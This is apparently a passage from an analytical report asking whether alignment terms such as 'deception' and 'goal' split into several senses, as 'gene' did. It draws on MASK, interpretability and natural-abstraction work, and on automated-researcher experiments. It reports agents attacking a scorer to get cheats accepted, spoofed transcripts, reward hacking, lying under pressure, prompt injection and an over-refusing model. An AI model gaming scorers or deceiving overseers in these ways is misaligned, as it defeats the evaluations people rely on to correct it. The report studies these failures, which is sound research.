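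Understanding the scorer does not have its own row because it was probably a means to getting results accepted. Behaviour alone may not show whether it was a means or a goal in itself. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. So if the agents could get their cheats accepted only by understanding the scorer, they would have looked at least as intent on understanding it as on getting the cheats accepted.

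Written reasoning can help distinguish means from ends, but the investigators had to treat it carefully. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Answering that requires knowing what training rewarded, not just what the agents were trying to do in July. If training had rewarded them for satisfying scorers by any means, the attack would be a case of pursuing the rewarded goal too well, and OpenAI would need to change the reward. If it had rewarded only honest solutions, the attack would be closer to what happened in CoinRun, and OpenAI would need to change the range of training situations. The agents' behaviour could be the same in both cases.

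### One theory for all four senses?

A formal theory of agency might still unite the four senses. MEG is a promising candidate because its formula accepts any utility function. Researchers can test how well the training reward predicts a system's behaviour, or search for the utility function that predicts it best. They can also make utility depend on the instruction, so that a system scores highly if it does whatever the prompt asks. MacDermott and colleagues hope to use utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states, which would extend the measure to representations inside the model.

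This would give researchers the common scale they now lack, but it would not settle which goal a system has. For the program that ran past the coin, MEG gives a higher score for reaching the end of the level than for the reward, but nothing in the formula makes either of them the program's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments could identify real goals as those that still predict behaviour when circumstances change. That is a good rule for choosing among utility functions, though it favours prediction over the other uses of the word "goal".

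Those uses explain much of the disagreement. A company that sells an assistant needs to know whether it follows instructions. The people who train it can change the reward directly, so they need to know what the reward encourages. Safety evaluators want to predict what the system will do in untested situations, and interpretability researchers want a warning before it acts. The third of the four conditions for splitting, that different tasks need different criteria, therefore clearly holds.

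The first two hold as well. In the early cases, the criteria agreed. The designers of a Go program wanted it to win, its training rewarded winning, and "it wants to win" was the best short prediction of its play, so nobody had to ask which of these was its goal. The criteria disagree in CoinRun, the useless key and the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers found the CoinRun and key cases by deliberately changing the situation.

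Whether one criterion can explain the others is an open question, as it is for deception. The training reward partly explains the others because it shapes what a system learns, but CoinRun shows that the same reward is compatible with more than one result. A steering representation could explain more. To show that a program like the CoinRun player has one, researchers would have to find an internal state that represents the end of the level, show that it predicts where the program goes in new levels, and change it so that the program goes somewhere else. Such experiments have worked for models' representations of their surroundings. Arghal and colleagues cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, whose internal representation of the board affects the moves it predicts. They describe the causal link between language model agents' representations of goals and their behavior as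 an open challenge.

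## How far does the comparison between genes and alignment terms hold?

This report's comparison between alignment terms and the gene appears to be new. The closest earlier attempt, *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses*, started from psychology. It discusses a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin, who argues that cognitive scientists often use "working memory" broadly at the start of a paper, as if it included will and agency, and then measure something much narrower. He proposes collecting and tracking the operational definitions from a wide range of papers. The post recommends doing the same for alignment terms, and lists "deception" and "goals" among the candidates.

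The term "gene" has a much longer history than any alignment term, so it can show what happens after a term splits. That history is a good guide to alignment terms only if the two cases are alike in relevant ways.

### What the different senses share

Rival gene concepts all concern DNA, so breeders and biochemists can connect their results by tracing them to the same place on a chromosome. The best candidate for a shared object behind "deception" and "goal" is the inside of a model. Two groups that define these terms differently can run the same open model on the same prompt and get the same activations.

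They may still divide those activations up differently. Researchers usually describe them in terms of "features", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that this word already has several meanings. A feature may be a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or a node in a circuit (a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour). All of these are parts of a model that researchers can alter, but the model doesn't come with a list of them. Suppose an invented model has only two activations:

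| Text | Activations | Description with two features | Description with three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white lie | (1, 0) | A | A |
| A forgery | (0, 1) | B | B |
| A forgery that contains a white lie | (1, 1) | A and B | C |

Both descriptions reproduce the numbers exactly. The first uses fewer features, and the second uses only one feature for each text. So whether the model represents a third kind of dishonesty depends on which description we use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same point about sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to find features in real models. The features these networks find are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. By contrast, biologists who disagree about whether an enhancer is a gene still agree on its sequence of bases.

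Researchers can also agree about an internal state and disagree about what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends separating a representation's vehicle (the state itself) from its content (what the state represents). The same activations might mean "I am lying" or "this text is about lying".

Whether something is deception also depends partly on facts outside the model. The assistant that quoted an old price for copper pipe misled the builder because he assumed the price was current, and no record of its activations would include his assumption. In this respect "deception" may be more like "life" than like "gene". *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life, and describes agency as taking various forms through various mechanisms that tend to solve common problems in similar ways. If deception is like this too, two groups can compare their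 verdicts on a shared transcript, but they can't assume they have found the same mechanism.

### Words that carry blame

Johannsen shortened "pangen" to "gene" to get rid of an unwanted theory, whereas alignment researchers took their terms from talk about people. *Rigor in AI* (2025) warns that such terms can mislead because they bring meanings that do not fit AI systems. In ordinary speech, "deception" is an accusation, and people blame someone who meant to mislead them more than someone who was careless. A company therefore has a reason to prefer a definition that requires intention, while its critics have a reason to prefer one that doesn't, even if they agree about what the model did.

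The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in a manuscript that values influence alignment research more strongly than they influence some other sciences. Values also influence genetics, as talk of a "gene for" a mental illness shows. But wheat breeders and biochemists seldom need to decide who is at fault, so they don't have to dispute each other's definitions.

New words might help. *Not a goal a goal like behavior* proposes "goal-like" and "deception-like", which avoid implying a malicious actor but are still ambiguous, since a habit of omission and a planned fraud are both deception-like. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) suggests replacing loaded words with longer phrases, at least in private thought. "Optimal", for example, becomes a phrase that states whose beliefs and preferences are the standard. Such phrases specify the sense but are slow to read.

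### Training against the measure

Developers replace their models within months, so a probe fitted to one model's activations may soon be of only historical interest. Researchers can avoid this if they keep studying the same open models, as geneticists did with the fruit fly, but a result on an old, small model may not hold for the newest ones.

A harder problem is that developers can train a model against the very test that defines the term. A gene does not change because a biologist has defined it. Suppose a model knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada but says "Toronto" when a user offers it a tip. MASK counts this as a lie because it contradicts the model's neutral answers. Training could remove the lie in at least four ways:

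| Neutral replies | Reply under pressure | MASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Ottawa | No lie |
| Toronto | Toronto | No lie, only an error |
| Sometimes Ottawa, sometimes Toronto | Toronto | No belief, so no lie |
| Ottawa | Declines to answer | No lie |

The developers wanted only the first result. Before training, applying MASK's rule or the everyday idea of lying may have given the same answer for nearly all of the model's replies. Training on the rule can produce replies for which the answers differ, so the second condition for splitting may be met without a new method of investigation. Developers can guard against this by also measuring accuracy and refusals.

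A recent experiment shows how large the effect can be. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to improve other models' scores on safety tests. In one run, the agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing, and received scores from a single test. On that test, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt injection tests, the method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap in one and widened it by 11.9 per cent in the other.

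Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Three teams each worked on a different test, and all improved their scores. When the researchers tried each team's best method on three tests that team had not worked on, the average change in score was close to zero.

### Reasons to expect one definition

Some differences between the two cases favour convergence. Researchers can make exact copies of a model, change one activation in one copy, run both on the same prompt and compare the results, which no geneticist could do with a fly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this a test of any proposed feature, because raising or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. If changing one feature reliably changed lies, misleading omissions and strategic plans, researchers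 would have a strong reason to define deception by that feature.

Geneticists had their first chromosome map in 1913 but could not isolate an animal gene until the 1970s. Alignment researchers can examine a model's internals as soon as its developer releases the weights. But better access does not always bring agreement. It led biologists to define the gene as a coding sequence in the early 1960s, and then to discover splicing, which complicated that definition.

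Engineers can also stipulate a definition, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does for "deceptive alignment". The term applies when an AI system pursues a long-horizon goal different from what people want, knows this, and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. This excludes the assistant with the old pipe price. But the definition relies on "goal", "knows" and "deliberately", so two teams could adopt it and still disagree about whether a particular system fits it. Including a test in the definition would prevent this, as the rules of the Gene Sweepstake did for counting genes.

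A reader of the post on "dirty concepts" suggested the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, as a model for defining terms. Its engineers have to agree because their machines must work together. AI companies can sell assistants without agreeing on what "deception" means, but a regulator or a shared evaluator could give them a similar reason to agree.

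### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most ambitious argument for convergence is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but nearly everything about them that matters elsewhere depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the physical world can be summarised in this way, that human concepts are typically such summaries, and that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same ones.

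*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result that supports part of this. The result concerns two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers but does not observe. It establishes when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

A coin shows how the argument works. Suppose it is one of two types, which land heads 20 or 80 per cent of the time, and we flip it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. The type meets two conditions:

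1. Either batch of flips alone reveals it, for all practical purposes.
2. Once we know it, the morning's flips tell us nothing more about the afternoon's.

Another agent uses a different variable, Y, which also meets the second condition. Suppose that some value of Y left the type open, with a probability *p* that it is the first type. Given that value, the two batches would be independent, so they would point to different types with probability

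2*p*(1 − *p*).

But the batches practically never disagree, so this must be close to zero, and *p* must be close to 0 or 1. Anyone who knows Y can therefore work out the type. Wentworth and Lorell show that their result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met.

To meet the conditions, deception would have to correspond to something like a single variable that researchers could read from both a model's words and its activations, and that fully explained the connection between them. When probes miss unfamiliar kinds of lies, that is evidence against a single variable covering every kind, though strategic deception might have its own.

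Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is also about concepts, so it could be true even if a word splits into several meanings. The classical gene and the coding sequence might both be natural abstractions that any competent biologist would discover, and English-speaking biologists would still call both of them genes. If Wentworth is right, researchers at different companies should arrive at the same few concepts, which would make translation between them easier, but they could still call all of those concepts "deception".

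Evidence from neural networks is mixed. Some researchers have claimed that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a common model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) found that the usual measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations do not really agree. When they compared each score with the scores chance would produce, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, but networks still agreed significantly about which items are close neighbours. So two networks might both place "flattery" next to "white lie" but arrange the whole set of dishonesty concepts differently.

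Agreement may also be weaker for the concepts that matter here. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method recovered the structure of concepts better for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition. "Deception" and "goal" belong in the second group. When a language model does share a human concept, it may have copied that concept from people. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that these models imitate the human picture of the world found in text, rather than the world itself. A model that learned "deception" this way could have learned the term's ambiguity too.

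The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is a more cautious alternative. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they evolved under similar pressures, and different learners may share concepts for the same reason. Such agreement can be real and useful, but a change in training may break it. This hypothesis fits the available evidence better than the stronger one. It also implies that developers who train against a measure of deception could undo the convergence the measure relies on.

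### What automated researchers need

People can often work with an unclear term because they notice when a result misses the point. Automated researchers, AI agents that run experiments largely by themselves, need a target that a computer can score. Chen and colleagues gave theirs ten, each defined as a specific behaviour. Four of them bear on deception and goals:

| Failure | Behaviour | Tests the agents worked on | Test they never saw |
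|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model privately knows to be false | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | Three tests of confidence and abstention | Science questions |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between a visible score and the real task, and tampering with a marking scheme | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
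| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Text adventures and a test of instrumental goals | Other games from the same collection |

In this table, the assistant that hid its failed search would fall under "concealing uncertainty", although OpenAI counts such a case as deception in its test of broken search tools. No row covers having the wrong goal as such.

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and saw one another's results. Their score combined several tests. For each test, the researchers calculated

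share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

and then took the geometric mean. Suppose a method closes 90, 90 and 0 per cent of the gap on three tests. The ordinary average is 60 per cent, but the geometric mean is zero, because it multiplies the three shares together before taking the cube root. A method that closes 40 per cent on each test scores 40. The agents therefore had to improve every test.

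This worked much better than using one test. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the test the agents had never seen. For deception, the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap on the parts of MASK. It trained the model to give its own honest answer whatever the pressure, using pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement.

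The improvement was smaller in an audit, where one AI model invented new scenarios to provoke the behaviour and a judge rated the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The reported deception method lowered the average from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28 per cent of the way to the safest score. For prompt injection, the average fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86 per cent of the way. The two audits used different models and scales, so the contrast is weak evidence, but we would expect it if "deception" covers more varied behaviour than "prompt injection" does. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the deception audit as the winner.

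None of these results shows that a fix for one sense of deception works for another. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie as two mechanisms, and warn that a fix for one may not transfer to the other. They deliberately chose an unseen test with the same mechanism as the tests the agents worked on. That is a sensible way to test a fix, but a headline that the agents had reduced "deception" would overstate the result.

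A blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claims that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers only to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. This is more accurate, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and, in doing so, chose what "deception" means.

Agents can find shortcuts even when the target is well chosen. In a later run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, the agents tried to reduce ten problems at once, of which only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty were also on the first list. The best method that the researchers accepted closed 22.9 per cent of the gap on deception. Another closed 48.6 per cent, but they rejected it because the model had begun to refuse more harmless requests. Without that check, they might have accepted a shortcut that only made the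 model look more honest.

Automated research could also push "deception" towards one meaning, because agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark, as Chen and colleagues point out. Lying under pressure has a benchmark, while confirmed cases of strategic deception are scarce. If agents produce most of the new results, "deception" may come to mean whatever they can score. That would be a poor reason to settle on a meaning. Geneticists settled on the coding sequence because it explained their other criteria for a gene, whereas a convenient benchmark does not explain the other criteria for deception.

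### Borrowing from gene databases

Gene databases remain useful without a settled definition because their curators say which kind of gene an entry is and what evidence supports it. Alignment researchers could do the same for their results, and also state which other senses they have tested. An entry for the deception result might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sense | Contradicting one's own belief under pressure |
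| Evidence | The model's replies, scored by MASK |
| Models | Gemma-2-2B, and another about 4.5 times as large |
| Carried over to | DeceptionBench and, in part, the audit |
| Not shown | Effect on following instructions to lie, on omissions or on strategic deception |

Before filling in the first line, researchers would need to check that the sense is clear and suits their purpose. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) offers a worksheet for validating a concept in this way, based on work in political science, psycholinguistics and other fields.

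The last two lines would take the most work to fill in. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues gave up separate benchmarks because ten problems with three to five tests each would have required 30 to 50 evaluations of every version of the model. They used a single audit instead, which was faster but relied on one judge for all ten problems. Entries would also go out of date much sooner than those for genes, since each new model would need its own.

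A company could also misuse labels by reporting only the sense of "deception" on which its model does best, even though everything in its entry would be true. An outside body could prevent this by deciding in advance which senses every company must report, but it would then have to choose among the definitions itself.
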